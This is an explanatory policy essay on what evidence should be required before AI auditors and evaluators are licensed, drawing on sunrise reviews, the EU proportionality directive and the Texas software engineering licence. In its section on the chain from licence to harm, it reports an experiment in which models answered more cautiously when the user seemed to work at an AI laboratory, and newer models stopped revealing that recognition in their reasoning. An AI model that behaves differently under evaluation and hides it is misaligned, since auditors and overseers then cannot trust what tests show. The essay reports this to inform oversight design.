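# What evidence should be required before AI auditors and evaluators are licensed

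## What is being licensed, and what it would mean for a licence to work

An AI auditor is an outside person or organisation that checks an AI system, or the company that built it, against a stated standard or law. An AI evaluator tests what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold, with or without a fixed standard. The work ranges from a bias check on a single program to the audits that *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes for developers of the most capable models, in which outsiders with deep access to confidential information verify a company's safety claims and judge its practices. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) reports over 524 companies in the British market for AI assurance, a broader term for such checks, and calls the quality of what they sell "currently unclear". Licensing is one possible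 remedy, but before adopting it a government has to decide what evidence would show that it makes AI safer.

The question became pressing in 2026, when AI agents under test broke into outside companies' systems and California legislated on AI auditors. On 12 September Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, urged the industry to improve its models more slowly and proposed placing outside evaluators inside the companies to verify the slowdown. Yet five days later, Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that no standard exists for what a rigorous AI audit involves. A state that licensed AI auditors now would be vouching for their competence at a task nobody has fully defined.

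### Four credentials and what each forbids

The simplest way to tell the credentials apart is by what a person may not do without them. Suppose an engineer named Mara leaves a software company and offers to check whether chatbots meet a published safety standard.

Under registration, Mara must put her name on an official list before she starts work. The National Governors Association's *Levels of Occupational Regulation* (2022) describes registration as giving the state one's name, address and services, with no proof of training. Utah's reviewer of occupational licences, OPLR (2025), notes that a state may also publish the list or require insurance. The law bars Mara from work only if she is not on the list.

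Certification is voluntary. If an auditor applies and passes, a public or private body states that she meets a standard. Without the certificate, she may still do the same audits as long as she does not call herself certified.

Accreditation is one level higher. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the American standards institute NIST, gives the international definition of accreditation as a third party's formal finding that a body is competent to carry out particular assessments. If Mara founds a firm that audits chatbots and issues certificates to those that pass, an accreditor would examine the firm's competence, consistency and impartiality. Accreditation forbids nothing by itself, and gains force only when a law or a large buyer requires certificates to come from accredited firms.

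A licensing requirement makes it illegal to do the work without a licence. If the state required one for auditing chatbots, an auditor named Mara would break the law by doing that work for pay without a licence, whatever she called herself, and a licensing board could end her career by revoking it.

Official labels are a poor guide to whether a credential is a licence. American states use the term "certified nurse aide", but the National Governors Association counts the certificate as a licence because nobody can work as a nurse aide in a federally regulated nursing home without it. OPLR has proposed a "mandatory certification" with entry qualifications, a protected field of work and lighter paperwork than a licence. This would also be a licence in practice, because it would forbid uncertified people from doing the protected work.

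The credentials discussed so far apply to the person or firm that does the checking. A government can instead certify or license AI systems and the companies that develop them. NTIA's *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), part of a report from the American government's adviser on telecommunications and information policy, discusses both a voluntary certificate for AI systems and a compulsory one before release. Some commenters, including OpenAI, told NTIA they supported licences for the most capable models. The UK government compared three ways of vouching for the checkers (certifying or registering individuals, certifying the processes they use, and accrediting their firms) but did not consider certificates for AI products. It favoured starting with individuals, but thought it might be premature to create a regulated body and professional standard immediately.

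The two kinds of credential can also be stacked. UKAS, Britain's national accreditation body, is developing accreditation for firms that certify companies' AI management systems to an international standard, ISO/IEC 42001. UKAS would vouch for the certifier, which would vouch for how the company organises its work. A company with sound procedures can still have a chatbot that misbehaves. Evidence for one credential also does not necessarily support the other. If certified developers had fewer accidents, that would be weak evidence for licensing auditors, since competent auditors without a licence might have issued the same certificates.

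### From licence to reduced harm

Licensing an auditor does not directly change any AI system. To reduce harm, the licence must select or train auditors who find and report more real faults, and the developer or a regulator must then act effectively on those reports.

Suppose a chatbot that answers questions about medicines recommends dangerous doses late in long conversations. The company hires Mara, a newly licensed auditor, to test it. If the licensing examination covered only the statute, the examiners admitted people who know the statute but cannot test a chatbot, and Mara is no better than the auditor the company would have found without licensing. Nobody knows how common this defect is. The economist Morris Kleiner, reviewing the research on licensing for IZA World of Labor, finds relatively little published work on whether results in a licensing examination predict safe, good service.

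Or Mara is excellent but misses the fault because the company gives her a demonstration version that cuts conversations short before the dangerous doses appear. The model may also behave differently under inspection. Krywko describes an August 2026 experiment in which Transluce, a nonprofit AI laboratory, kept the tasks the same and varied who the user appeared to be. Models tended to answer more cautiously when the user seemed to work at an AI laboratory, though the effects were small on average. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the user, but newer ones no longer do, which makes the behaviour harder to spot.

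Suppose instead that she finds the fault. The company pays her fee and will choose next year's auditor, so she mentions the doses as a minor point in an appendix. Rules on independence may not prevent this, because some commenters warned NTIA that auditors who are independent on paper can still be influenced by those who pay them. Contracts can also limit what evaluators report. Amodei's proposal would let Anthropic redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary passages from evaluators' findings, but not redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable.

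A frank audit report can go unread, and if no rule obliges the company to fix the fault and no regulator sees the report, the chatbot goes on recommending the same doses. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, advise developers to commit before an audit to the specific actions they will take for particular results. Fixing the fault may still not reduce the number of poisonings, if most of them came from an unaudited rival product or if next month's update brings the fault back. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

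Because every link has to hold, moderate doubts about each one amount to a large doubt about the whole chain. If each of the five links independently had an 80 per cent chance of holding, the chain would hold about one time in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). These figures are invented, but they show why confidence in the examination alone does not justify much confidence that the licence works.

Some benefit could arise outside the chain. Brundage and colleagues argue that a developer who expects an outside review may invest in safeguards before any auditor has found anything. But this is a benefit of audits, and it would count in favour of a licence only if developers responded more to the prospect of a licensed auditor than to that of an unlicensed one.

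### Four grades of evidence

Evidence about a licence may bear on one link or on all of them, and it can be sorted into four grades accordingly.

Expert opinion and analogy are the lowest grade of evidence. Stein and colleagues compared nine auditing regimes, mostly American, in fields such as aviation, telecommunications and finance. They found that public bodies took a larger part in audits where potential harm was high, risks were uncertain, information was sensitive and claims were costly to verify. The comparison is useful for designing a scheme but cannot show that the design works, and they state that they did not measure how effective the regimes were. NTIA quotes research that "strongly supports training, standardization, and accreditation" for AI auditors, and that research also draws on experience in other sectors, including pharmaceuticals and aviation.

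Competence tests, which record what auditors know or can do under examination, are a grade higher. A practical test, in which examiners plant ten faults in a system and count how many each candidate finds, gives better evidence than a written paper because it partly tests the second link, though it can include only faults the examiners have thought of.

The third grade is observed change in the quality of real audits. Brundage and colleagues suggest measuring whether auditors given the same evidence reach similar conclusions, and having a separate auditor with equal access repeat an audit. Either would help show whether auditors find and report faults. Agreement is an imperfect sign, though, because two auditors trained on the same checklist can miss the same thing. Auditors also have an incentive to work to any published measure of quality.

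Outcome evidence, meaning measured changes in harm, is the highest grade and the only one that covers the whole chain. Such evidence exists for other occupations, and it is mixed. The Institute for Justice campaigns against licensing, yet its *Steep Consumer and Economic Costs With Limited Benefits* acknowledges evidence that licensing midwives in the early twentieth century reduced deaths of mothers and infants. But Kleiner's review for IZA World of Labor reports that American restrictions on what nurse practitioners may do without a physician's supervision raised the price of healthy-child examinations by 10 per cent and had no effect on child mortality.

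These grades rank evidence by how directly it bears on harm, not by how well it was gathered, so a careful study of audit quality may deserve more weight than a careless comparison of accident rates.

The usual carelessness lies in the choice of comparison. The effect of a scheme is the difference between what happened with it and what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe what would have happened, which researchers call the counterfactual, so they have to estimate it. Suppose that a state introduces a voluntary certificate for AI auditors. In the following year, 100 chatbots whose makers hired certified auditors cause 8 serious incidents, and 100 chatbots whose makers hired uncertified auditors cause 18. The certificate seems to have prevented ten. But in the year before it existed, the same two groups caused 10 and 20:

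| | Year before the certificate | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makers who hired certified auditors | 10 | 8 | −2 |
| Makers who hired uncertified auditors | 20 | 18 | −2 |

The gap of ten existed before certification, because careful companies were more likely to seek certified auditors. This is a selection effect, meaning a difference between certified and uncertified parties that existed before certification and that certification did not cause. The fall from 10 to 8 isn't evidence that the certificate worked either, because incidents also fell by two among the other companies. If the careful companies would have followed the same trend without the certificate, their counterfactual figure is also 8, and the certificate had no effect. If their incidents had fallen to 5, the estimate would be that the certificate prevented three. Both estimates assume a common trend, and anyone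 using them would have to defend that assumption. A compulsory licence makes the effect harder to estimate, because it leaves no unlicensed auditors in the state for comparison.

### The costs to set against the benefit

A licence that prevents some harm can still have drawbacks that outweigh the benefit. One is a smaller supply of auditors. NTIA warned that credentials that are too strict, or controlled by too few bodies, could artificially limit the number of evaluators. Audits could then find fewer faults in total, even if each audit is better. If 100 audits a year find ten serious faults each, they find 1,000 in all. If a licence raises the average to twelve but leaves enough staff for only 75 audits, the total drops to 900. Brundage and colleagues would reduce this effect by letting people without accreditation work on audits in limited roles.

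Scarcity also raises fees. Across the studies in Kleiner's review for IZA World of Labor, practices related to licensing raised prices by between 5 and 33 per cent. His examples come from dentistry and nursing, whereas AI auditors sell to far fewer and much larger customers, so the range suggests a risk of higher fees but is a poor guide to their size. Small firms would feel any increase most. According to a survey cited by the UK government, approval under the Common Criteria, an international cybersecurity certification scheme, took six months to a year on average, and many firms stayed out because of the expense.

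Licensing can also favour established practitioners. New licensing laws often contain "grandparent clauses", which exempt existing practitioners from the standards that newcomers must meet, and professions can raise their entry requirements later, as American accountants did when they moved from four years of university training to five. Established developers may benefit too. Engine, one of the commenters whom NTIA cites, feared that compulsory licences for AI systems would build a "regulatory moat" around large companies. An expensive compulsory audit could have a similar effect on start-ups.

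For reasons like these, Kleiner recommends replacing some licences with certification, which informs buyers but still lets them choose whom to hire. The argument fits AI auditors less well than interior designers, because the developer is the auditor's customer but a bad audit mostly harms other people. A developer may prefer a lenient auditor to a good one, and a voluntary certificate does not prevent that. This is probably the best argument for requiring a licence, although a licence helps only if it keeps lenient auditors out.

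Licensing can also create false reassurance. Financial auditors call this problem the expectations gap. The public believes that an audit guarantees things outside the auditor's mandate, such as the absence of fraud. The gap could be wide in a field without settled methods, and the UK government cautions that certifying an assurance process in such a field may imply a consensus that does not exist. Someone who reads that a licensed auditor has approved the medicine chatbot may stop checking doses with a pharmacist. If enough people do so, poisonings could rise even while the audits improve.

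## Legal tests that a proposed licence must pass: American sunrise reviews and the EU proportionality directive

Because a licence has drawbacks even when it works, some governments require a formal justification before creating one. In an American sunrise review, officials study an unregulated occupation and report to the state legislature on whether the public needs protection from bad practitioners. States began passing sunrise laws in the mid-1970s. *Too Many Licenses* (Sanchez, Smith Pohl and Knepper, 2022) counted 22 states with such a law and collected reports from 15 of them. The European Union has required its member states to carry out a similar review since 2020. Both procedures show what lawmakers already accept as sufficient reason to restrict an occupation, though neither was designed for AI auditors.

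### How an American sunrise review works

Suppose Colorado's AI auditors form an association and ask the state to license their trade. The Colorado General Assembly's *General assembly sunrise review of new regulation of occupations and professions* allows any interested party to apply. The association would have to describe the occupation, estimate how many people practise it, define the problem regulation would solve, and set out the benefits and costs. The application would go to the Office of Policy, Research and Regulatory Reform (COPRRR), a small research unit in the state's Department of Regulatory Agencies. If the association applied in the second half of a year, the office would report by the end of the following June.

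COPRRR's *Sunrise Reviews*, a guide for applicants, lists the criteria in force since July 2022. Staff must judge whether unregulated practice "clearly harms or endangers the health, safety or welfare of the public". They also consider whether practitioners use independent judgment or work under supervision, whether the public would benefit from an assurance of competence, and whether other means would protect the public more cost-effectively. The final criterion is whether excluding applicants with criminal records serves public safety or protects consumers.

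For AI auditors the harm criterion is harder to meet than it looks, because the danger has to come from unregulated practice of the occupation. The association would need to show that incompetent or compliant auditors had passed dangerous systems, or were likely to. Evidence of many accidents caused by chatbots would not be enough. Cases of bad auditing are hard to collect, since someone poisoned on a chatbot's advice will seldom know who audited it. Anecdotes would also count for little. Brian Tobias, the office's director, told Sanchez and colleagues that his staff look for complaints that are specific and "would merit disciplinary action".

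The office may decline to review a proposal that would regulate fewer than 250 people, which could easily be true of AI auditors in a single state. It may also decline if at least 33 other states already regulate the occupation, so a widely adopted licence can reach the legislature without a new review of whether it is justified. If the department verifies documents showing an imminent threat to the public, a council of legislators holds a hearing within 30 days, and the department can skip the review if the council agrees about the threat.

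After the report, the association must still find legislators to introduce a bill. It may do so whatever the office recommended, and the General Assembly decides whether the bill passes.

Washington State sets out its tests more fully in *Regulation of Health Professions*, a 1983 act. The act covers only health occupations, and AI auditors would fall under a separate law for other trades. The act starts from a presumption that anyone may enter a health profession unless there is "an overwhelming need" to restrict entry. Unregulated practice must be clearly able to cause harm, and the potential for harm must be "easily recognizable and not remote or dependent upon tenuous argument". The public must also need assurance of practitioners' ability and be likely to benefit from it, and there must be no more cost-effective way to protect people.

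According to the Washington State Department of Health's *Sunrise Reviews*, the group that wants the credential works with legislators on a draft bill and sends a report to the chair of a House health committee, who then asks the department for a review. As in Colorado, the legislature makes the final decision.

Under the act, if Washington's legislators find that an occupation needs regulation, they should choose the mildest form that still protects the public. Lawyers call this the least-restrictive-alternative test. The act lists five measures and attaches a condition to each. The AI audit examples in the table do not come from the act.

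| Condition | Measure | Example for AI audits |
|---|---|---|
| Existing civil and criminal law does not stop the harm | Stricter civil actions and prosecutions | Injured people may sue an auditor who negligently passed a system |
| A service performed for individuals involves a hazard | Inspections, enforced by court order | State inspectors repeat a sample of each firm's audits |
| The threat is relatively small | Registration | The state keeps a list of auditors |
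| Consumers may have good reason to rely on the practitioner | Certification | Only people who pass a test may call themselves certified |
| Nothing milder can regulate the occupation adequately | Licensing | Nobody may audit without permission |

Sanchez and colleagues illustrate the logic with restaurant cooks. Licensing cooks might prevent some food poisoning, but inspecting kitchens addresses the danger more directly, and no state licenses cooks. Under the act, supporters of an AI auditor licence would likewise have to explain why the state should examine auditors instead of repeating some of their audits. They might answer, for example, that inspectors able to repeat an audit are as scarce as good auditors.

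The California Legislature's *2009 California Government Code* (2009) requires the author or sponsor of a bill that creates a new licensed profession to prepare a plan before the legislature considers the bill. The plan must contain "specific evidence of need" and the full range of alternatives, including doing nothing, using an existing board and leaving the problem to federal or local agencies, with a reason for rejecting each. The California Legislature's *California § 9148.4*, which contains this requirement, has stood unamended since 1994. Its weakness is that the person who wants the profession licensed writes the plan. In the 2009 version of the code, a joint committee of the legislature evaluated a plan only when the chair of the relevant policy committee asked. The rules also apply only to new state boards and new categories of licensed professional, so a bill that only registered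 AI auditors might fall outside them.

### The European proportionality test

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2018/958* (2018) requires a member state to assess whether a restriction on a profession is proportionate before adopting it. The requirement also applies to professions that a state is only considering regulating, so it would probably cover a national licence for AI auditors that depended on qualifications. It does not apply where another EU law sets specific requirements and leaves member states no choice about how to apply them.

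The EU proportionality test comes from the case law of the EU's Court of Justice. A restriction must not discriminate by nationality or residence. It must serve a public interest, be suitable for achieving its aim and go no further than necessary. The state has to consider the risks to customers, professionals and third parties, and whether existing rules such as product safety law already deal with them. It must also weigh the effect on consumer choice and service quality, and compare the proposal with less restrictive measures.

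How thoroughly a state must look for milder measures than licensing depends on who is at risk. If only customers are at risk, and they can reasonably choose between qualified and unqualified practitioners, the directive's preamble says the state should protect the professional title or keep a register, and leave the work open to all. The state may reserve the work for qualified people where there is a risk of serious harm to public health or a similar interest. AI audits fit this second case better than most commercial services do, because a lenient audit mostly endangers third parties.

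The state bears the burden of proof, but it can meet that burden with a reasoned forecast. The directive requires states to support a restriction with "qualitative and, wherever possible and relevant, quantitative elements". The preamble calls for specific evidence and an objective analysis showing that the risks are genuine, but adds that a state need not produce any particular study beforehand. It also states that a measure with no effect on the problem is unsuitable. This comes close to requiring that the measure work, but a government cannot observe a measure's effect before adopting it, so it can only argue that the measure will work.

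The state that proposes a rule also assesses whether it is proportionate, and no European body has to approve the assessment in advance. The directive does, however, require the state to do so in "an objective and independent manner". The state must publish its reasons in an EU database, where other governments and interested parties may comment, and its own courts must be able to review the result.

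The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2024) shows that two thirds of member states were late in writing the directive into national law. The Commission took action against 23 member states for writing it into law incorrectly. Half of the 24 states that answered its survey named cases in which the test had blocked, changed or deterred a disproportionate rule, but the Commission could not check those answers. It examined the assessments that states had filed for 112 new or amended requirements up to the end of 2023, and found that they frequently lacked supporting evidence or data.

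Two states also reported a concern that the test might discourage updates to existing rules, even simple ones to a training curriculum. The European Commission replied that changes with little or no effect on access need little or no assessment. The concern would be more serious for AI auditors than for surveyors. What an AI auditor needs to know may change every few months, and a change that makes the examination harder does restrict access.

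### One review from start to finish

Dialysis technicians run the machines that clean the blood of people whose kidneys have failed. Their mistakes can kill, so the occupation looks like a strong candidate for a licence. In 2006 COPRRR reviewed a request to license or certify the technicians in Colorado. Unusually, patients supported the request. Sanchez and colleagues use the review as an example of a thorough one.

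The staff interviewed the applicants, patients, technicians and people from the national bodies that certify technicians. They read the licensing laws of other states and spoke to the officials who ran them. They asked Colorado's health department and nursing board how many complaints about technicians they had received and of what kind, and consulted the federal agencies that oversee dialysis. The office also visited dialysis centres around Denver and examined the training that centres gave.

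In its most recent review of dialysis technicians, the occupation in the study, the office accepted that dialysis can threaten patients' lives. But the complaints generally concerned infection control and quality of care, which the office concluded did not relate directly to technicians' skills, education or training. It found "a lack of evidence" that compulsory training or a licence would lower the risk. It also considered patients' support "sometimes misplaced", because patients often believed that certification and licensing meant more than they did.

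Judging whether a licence would reduce harm requires this kind of reasoning. The danger was real, but as far as the office could tell, testing individual technicians would not address its cause. An AI auditor licence could fail in the same way if the main obstacle is that companies restrict what auditors can see.

Colorado's legislature licensed dialysis technicians even though more than one review had not recommended it. Of five states that reviewed the occupation, four concluded that a licence was unwarranted, yet four ended up with one. This doesn't settle whether the legislators were wrong, because Colorado's review office had found no evidence that a licence would help, which is different from finding evidence that it would not.

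### What reviewers recommended and what legislatures did

Sanchez and colleagues gathered 397 reports from 1985 to 2017. Some covered several occupations, so the researchers counted 494 separate reviews. They work for the Institute for Justice, whose clients include a lactation consultant whom a new Georgia licence would have barred from her job. They read the results as a warning against licensing. The counts come from public documents, so the institute's views probably matter less for the figures than for the conclusions.

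Occupational and professional associations started 83 per cent of the reviews where the researchers could identify who made the request. Consumers started 4 per cent, sometimes jointly with the industry. About three quarters of all requests were for a licence. Reviewers recommended a licence in only 20 per cent of reviews, and in 54 per cent they concluded that the state needed no new regulation. They recommended licences slightly more often for health occupations, in about a quarter of reviews.

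Legislatures were more generous. By 2018 they had licensed the occupation in 41 per cent of cases, about twice as often as reviewers had recommended. Reviewers had failed to support 273 of the new licences requested, and legislatures enacted 84 of those. Still, the recommendation seems to have counted for something:

| Reviewer's advice on a requested new licence | Share that became law | Average time to become law |
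|---|---|---|
| Recommended the licence | 73% | About 2 years |
| Recommended against it | 36% | Nearly 8 years |

These figures do not show that the reviews changed legislators' minds. Sanchez and colleagues acknowledge that legislators may have reached the same view as the reviewers independently. A better test would compare states with and without sunrise laws, which they leave to future research. They also say that a sunrise law might increase the number of licences by giving occupations an official path to licensing.

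In their data, Arizona's reviewers recommended a new licence in 61 per cent of reviews, against 8 per cent in Colorado. Arizona's reviewers were committees of legislators who met once or a few times and relied mostly on what interested parties told them, while Colorado's full-time analysts took most of a year. The wording of the law does not explain the gap, since the Institute for Justice's *Colorado Consistently Produces Some of the Nation’s Strongest Sunrise Reports* notes that Colorado's statute, unlike many others, does not oblige the office to recommend the least restrictive option. Sanchez and colleagues attribute the difference to independence, time and a sceptical culture, though an office that takes pride in restraining regulation may also reject some licences that would have done good. For an AI auditor licence, the choice of reviewer would probably matter more than the wording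 of the criteria.

Applicants can also try again, so a sunrise review delays a weak proposal more reliably than it stops one. Colorado's private investigators sought a licence five times between 1985 and 2014 before they got it. Among occupations that Colorado reviewed more than once, reviewers recommended a licence in 3 per cent of the earlier reviews and 22 per cent of the final ones. The evidence may have improved in some of these cases, but in others the applicants may have learned to argue better, or the officials who had turned them down may have left.

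### What economists can add

Sunrise laws do not require the kind of study an economist would do. Sanchez and colleagues found that reviewers rarely if ever attempted one, and suggest that the data seldom exist for a single occupation. The omission matters more now that about one in four American workers needs a licence, up from about one in 20 in the 1950s.

Research on existing licences does not support a general presumption that they make a service safer, or that they fail to. Of the two health results described earlier, the one on midwives favours restriction and the one on nurse practitioners does not. One possible reason is that midwives' licences controlled who could enter the occupation at all, at a time when training varied enormously, while the limits on nurse practitioners restricted what people with advanced training could do without a doctor. A rule can help when it keeps out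 dangerous practitioners, but it may have only drawbacks when nearly everyone is already competent.

On that reading, the likely effect of an AI auditor licence depends on how bad the worst auditors are now and whether a licensing examination could identify them. Research on other occupations cannot answer either question, so a government would have to study AI auditors directly.

### Proof of harm and a forecast of benefit

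Several of these laws address whether a licence would work. Washington's committees may ask applicants how far regulation "can reasonably be expected" to reduce specific problems. Arizona's reviewers may ask much the same, and Utah's must consider whether a rule would significantly reduce the risk. In California, the sponsor's plan must describe "the specific manner" in which the new profession would achieve its benefit. But a plausible prediction is enough in every case, so in terms of the four grades of evidence, a proposal can pass on expert opinion and analogy.

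Washington demands stronger evidence only when a bill would make continuing education compulsory. In 1984 its legislature declared that this refresher training, which many licence-holders must take, had "not been proven to be an effective method" of keeping practitioners competent. Any bill that requires it should therefore come with evidence that it has proved effective in the profession concerned, which is a higher standard than Washington sets for the licence itself.

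The practical defence of this is that a new licence has no results to study until it exists, whereas a state can study refresher courses among people who already hold licences. The defence is weaker once another state has tried the same licence. For AI auditors, a government could also run a voluntary certificate first and see whether certified auditors find more faults than uncertified ones. Neither the three states' laws nor the directive requires a government to look for such evidence.

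An AI auditor licence could therefore pass all of these tests even if it did not improve audits. Its supporters would need some documented failures by unlicensed auditors, a sensible explanation of how licensing would prevent them, and reasons why lawsuits or a register would not be enough. They would not have to show that candidates who pass the examination catch more faults than candidates who fail.

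These tests could also block a licence that would work. Six of the 15 states that Sanchez and colleagues studied look for evidence of past harm, and Hawaii's law gives abuses by practitioners "great weight". This is reasonable for massage therapists, whose failures are frequent enough to produce regular complaints. It suits AI evaluators less well if the failure that matters most is rare but harms very many people. Washington's bar on remote harms and tenuous arguments could exclude such a case altogether, although Colorado has an emergency route for dangers that cannot wait for a full study.

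These laws come closest to requiring evidence of outcomes in their provisions for reviewing a licence after it has been adopted. California's plan must name the performance standards that the state will later use to review the new profession. The European Union requires governments to keep checking that a restriction is proportionate, and the directive's preamble says they should look at its actual effects. The European Commission found defects in how 11 member states had written this duty into national law, though ten of them have since corrected the problem or made progress. The Commission also suggested, as good practice rather than an obligation, that governments require data from before and after every reform of a profession.

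## The dispute over licensing software engineers

American computing societies argued over a similar licence a generation ago. In June 1998 the Texas Board of Professional Engineers began to license software engineers. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) opposed the move, mainly because it did not believe that a licence would make software safer. Sunrise reviewers start with a different question, which is whether the public needs protection.

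### What Texas required

Texas has reserved the professional title "engineer" for licensed people since 1937, but by the 1990s many unlicensed programmers called themselves software engineers. Speed, former executive director of the state's engineering board, writes in *What Do You Mean I Can't Call Myself a Software Engineer?* (1999) that the title had become so common that the board feared its rules would unduly burden these programmers. Speed describes the new software engineering licence as a way to simplify their entry into the profession.

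No examination in software existed, so the Texas Board of Professional Engineers (1998) announced that until someone developed one, it would license software engineers only by waiving the examination requirement for people with long experience. Applicants needed a suitable degree, 16 years of engineering work (12 for those with an accredited engineering degree) and nine references, five of them from licensed engineers. The board therefore relied on careers and reputations as signs of competence.

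The licensing requirement also did not apply to most of the people who wrote dangerous software. The law covered software for engineered systems such as machinery and power networks, but generally not financial or business software. It exempted full-time employees who worked only on their employer's facilities or products, and a 2003 bill in the Texas Legislature specified that such products include computer software. A consultant who wrote code for a pacemaker company needed a licence, but the company's own programmers did not.

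### ACM's objections

ACM had worked with the IEEE Computer Society, another professional body, since 1993 on making software engineering a profession. When the Texas board asked both societies to help define an examination, ACM appointed an advisory panel. The panel asked the board's representatives why they wanted to license software engineers, and they answered, "To assure the public safety." ACM's viewpoint article *Not Now, Not Like This* explains that this answer raised the scientific question of whether any test could ensure that people who passed it would never write a program that endangered the public. The panel agreed that no licence available at the time could ensure this. Programming had no equivalent of building codes, and programmers lacked even the vocabulary to discuss whether a program was structurally sound.

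A fair test of licensing is whether people who pass the examination do less harm than people who fail it, and whether the difference justifies the cost. No occupation could show that licensing prevents all harm, since licensed doctors also harm patients.

ACM's governing council voted in May 1999 to oppose licensing as premature and ineffective. It then created two task forces. One assessed the effort to define a body of knowledge for software engineering, and the other studied safety-critical software, whose failure can injure or kill people. In June 2000 the council withdrew ACM from its joint committee with the IEEE Computer Society because it thought the committee's work had become too closely tied to licensing.

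Knight and Leveson's *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?* (2002) summarises the findings of the task force on safety-critical software, which they chaired. The task force included a specialist in certifying aircraft software and a vice-president of a maker of implantable medical devices. Its members met examination officials, safety regulators and supporters of licensing, and concluded unanimously that the existing engineering licence would be neither practical nor effective for software.

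One of their objections concerned the body of knowledge, meaning the recorded facts and methods that a competent practitioner should know. Examiners need one to write questions. An IEEE committee was compiling one for software engineering in general, but it had expressly left out the knowledge that safety-critical systems require. Researchers had also done relatively little scientific evaluation of software engineering techniques, so experts had little evidence for deciding what belonged in the examination.

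Agreement on content would not have been enough, because candidates who know the material may still write unsafe software. Knight and Leveson had several reasons to doubt that the examination would predict safe work:

- Every candidate first had to pass a general engineering examination that included chemistry, fluid mechanics and thermodynamics.
- Examiners used only multiple-choice questions, because candidates had brought legal challenges over subjective marking. The task force thought this format unlikely to measure skill in safety-critical software.
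- The pass mark aimed at minimal competence, and a stricter one would have been hard to defend while employers were short of programmers.
- Examiners typically revised an examination every three years, too slowly for software.

Even a good examination would have changed little, because nearly everyone who wrote safety-critical software was a company or government employee and therefore exempt from needing a licence. This is ACM's best argument against licensing.

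ACM also feared that licences would give the public false assurance. Its council expected people to read a licence as an authoritative statement that the holder could produce reliable software, and it thought the field was too immature to support such a statement. Most members of the advisory panel worried that even helping with the Texas examination would "lull people into thinking we do know how to assure the public safety". Neither the panel nor the task force measured whether people read licences this way.

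The task force relied on expert opinion, not evidence of outcomes, and did not compare software written by licensed and unlicensed engineers. Its findings count against adopting the Texas licence as it stood, but do not show that every possible licence would fail.

### The supporters' case

Accountability was one of the supporters' main concerns. Laplante (2011), in *Safe and Secure Software Systems and the Role Professional Licensure*, imagined a hot-pizza vending machine that explodes because of a software error and badly burns two people. In his scenario, an entrepreneur with no formal education wrote the code and a vending company later bought it. Laplante, who chaired the committee developing the national software examination, asked who would be liable and whether anyone could have reduced the risk. A licence partly answers both questions if the law also requires a licensed engineer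 to approve the software, because that engineer can be held accountable for a failure and so has a reason to reject unsafe software.

ACM's task force saw the same accountability partly as a drawback. American courts had rejected malpractice suits against software engineers because software engineering was not a licensed profession. Licensing would make such suits possible, and Knight and Leveson worried that juries and insurers, who are not engineers, would gradually decide what counted as good practice. An injured customer might reasonably prefer that to having no claim against the engineer.

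The disciplinary record of the Texas Board of Professional Engineers gives some idea of how a licence holds people to account. According to the board's newsletter, one engineer allegedly reported to the city of Llano that a building was safe for use as a dance hall, without listing the restrictions its safe use required. The board reprimanded him, fined him $1,000 and sent him on an ethics course. A state would want to do something similar to an AI auditor who approved a dangerous system. But in three months of 1997–98 the board also issued 22 fines, 19 of them for $150, for failures to keep records or to communicate with it, which are much easier for boards to prove than bad judgment.

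The computer scientist David Parnas is among the most persistent advocates of licensing. In *Software Engineering*, Parnas (2021) argues that buyers often cannot tell a competent developer from an incompetent one, and that the public bears the consequences. He cites the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed after what he describes as bad software design. He also notes that licensed engineers are supposed to put public safety before their employer's profit.

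Parnas agrees with ACM that attempts to define a body of knowledge seem bound to fail. Software knowledge is vast, much of it becomes irrelevant within a few years, and a lot of it concerns particular tools. He would instead test capabilities, meaning what candidates can do with a small set of lasting principles. This is a good reply to the objection that an exam would always be out of date, but he acknowledges that the field has not agreed on a list of capabilities either.

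Parnas also accepts the point about exemptions. He considers any progress on licensing "almost inconsequential" without "demand-side legislation", his term for laws that reserve certain products and services for licensed professionals. So he and the ACM task force largely agree about a Texas-style licence but disagree about the remedy. Parnas would extend the requirement to the people who build critical software, while Knight and Leveson wanted governments to consider inspecting the software itself, among other alternatives.

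Some members of ACM's advisory panel had a different reason to begin early. They thought the process of licensing might itself help the field mature. Kennedy and Vardi's *A Rice University Perspective on Software Engineering Licensing* (2002) predicts nearly the opposite. Kennedy and Vardi taught computer science at Rice University in Texas, and thought that accrediting its engineering degrees had already stifled new courses. They feared that a software licence would pressure computing departments to seek accreditation too. Parnas still found no agreed list of capabilities 23 years after Texas began licensing. This is only weak evidence against the hope that standards would follow, because so few people took part.

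### The national examination and its 81 candidates

By May 2002 the Texas board listed 44 currently licensed engineers who specialised in software. Kennedy and Vardi judged that licensing had had "practically no effect, either positive or negative". No student had asked them about it, and their graduates at Texas software companies described it as basically invisible. They admitted they had been sceptics from the outset, and they did not measure the quality of anyone's software.

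In 2006 Texas stopped licensing software engineers on experience alone. Candidates then had to take an examination in another branch of engineering until a software one existed. NSPE, the national society for licensed engineers, developed a software examination with the Texas board and two IEEE organisations, according to its *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018). The examination became available nationwide in 2013. Laplante forecast in *Safe and secure software systems* that at least ten states would require licences for certain software engineers by 2013, and probably every state within a few years.

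Few people took the software engineering exam. NCEES, the council that runs engineering exams for the state boards, counted 81 candidates in the first five annual sittings. In April 2017 only 15 people took the software exam for the first time, compared with 55 for naval architecture and 317 for chemical engineering. NCEES reviews any exam that attracts fewer than 50 first-time candidates in two consecutive sittings, and in February 2018 its board decided to end the software exam after April 2019.

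Tim Miller, the council's director of examination services, told NSPE that few software graduates seemed to be taking the general engineering examination, which came first. He added that people have little reason to sit an examination if state boards do not regulate the work. Britain, which had no licensing requirement, had a similar experience. In a note printed with Speed's article, the consultant Trevor Burridge wrote that British software engineers had been able to earn chartered status, a protected title, for about a decade. He thought only a small minority applied for any form of professional membership, because employers did not ask for it.

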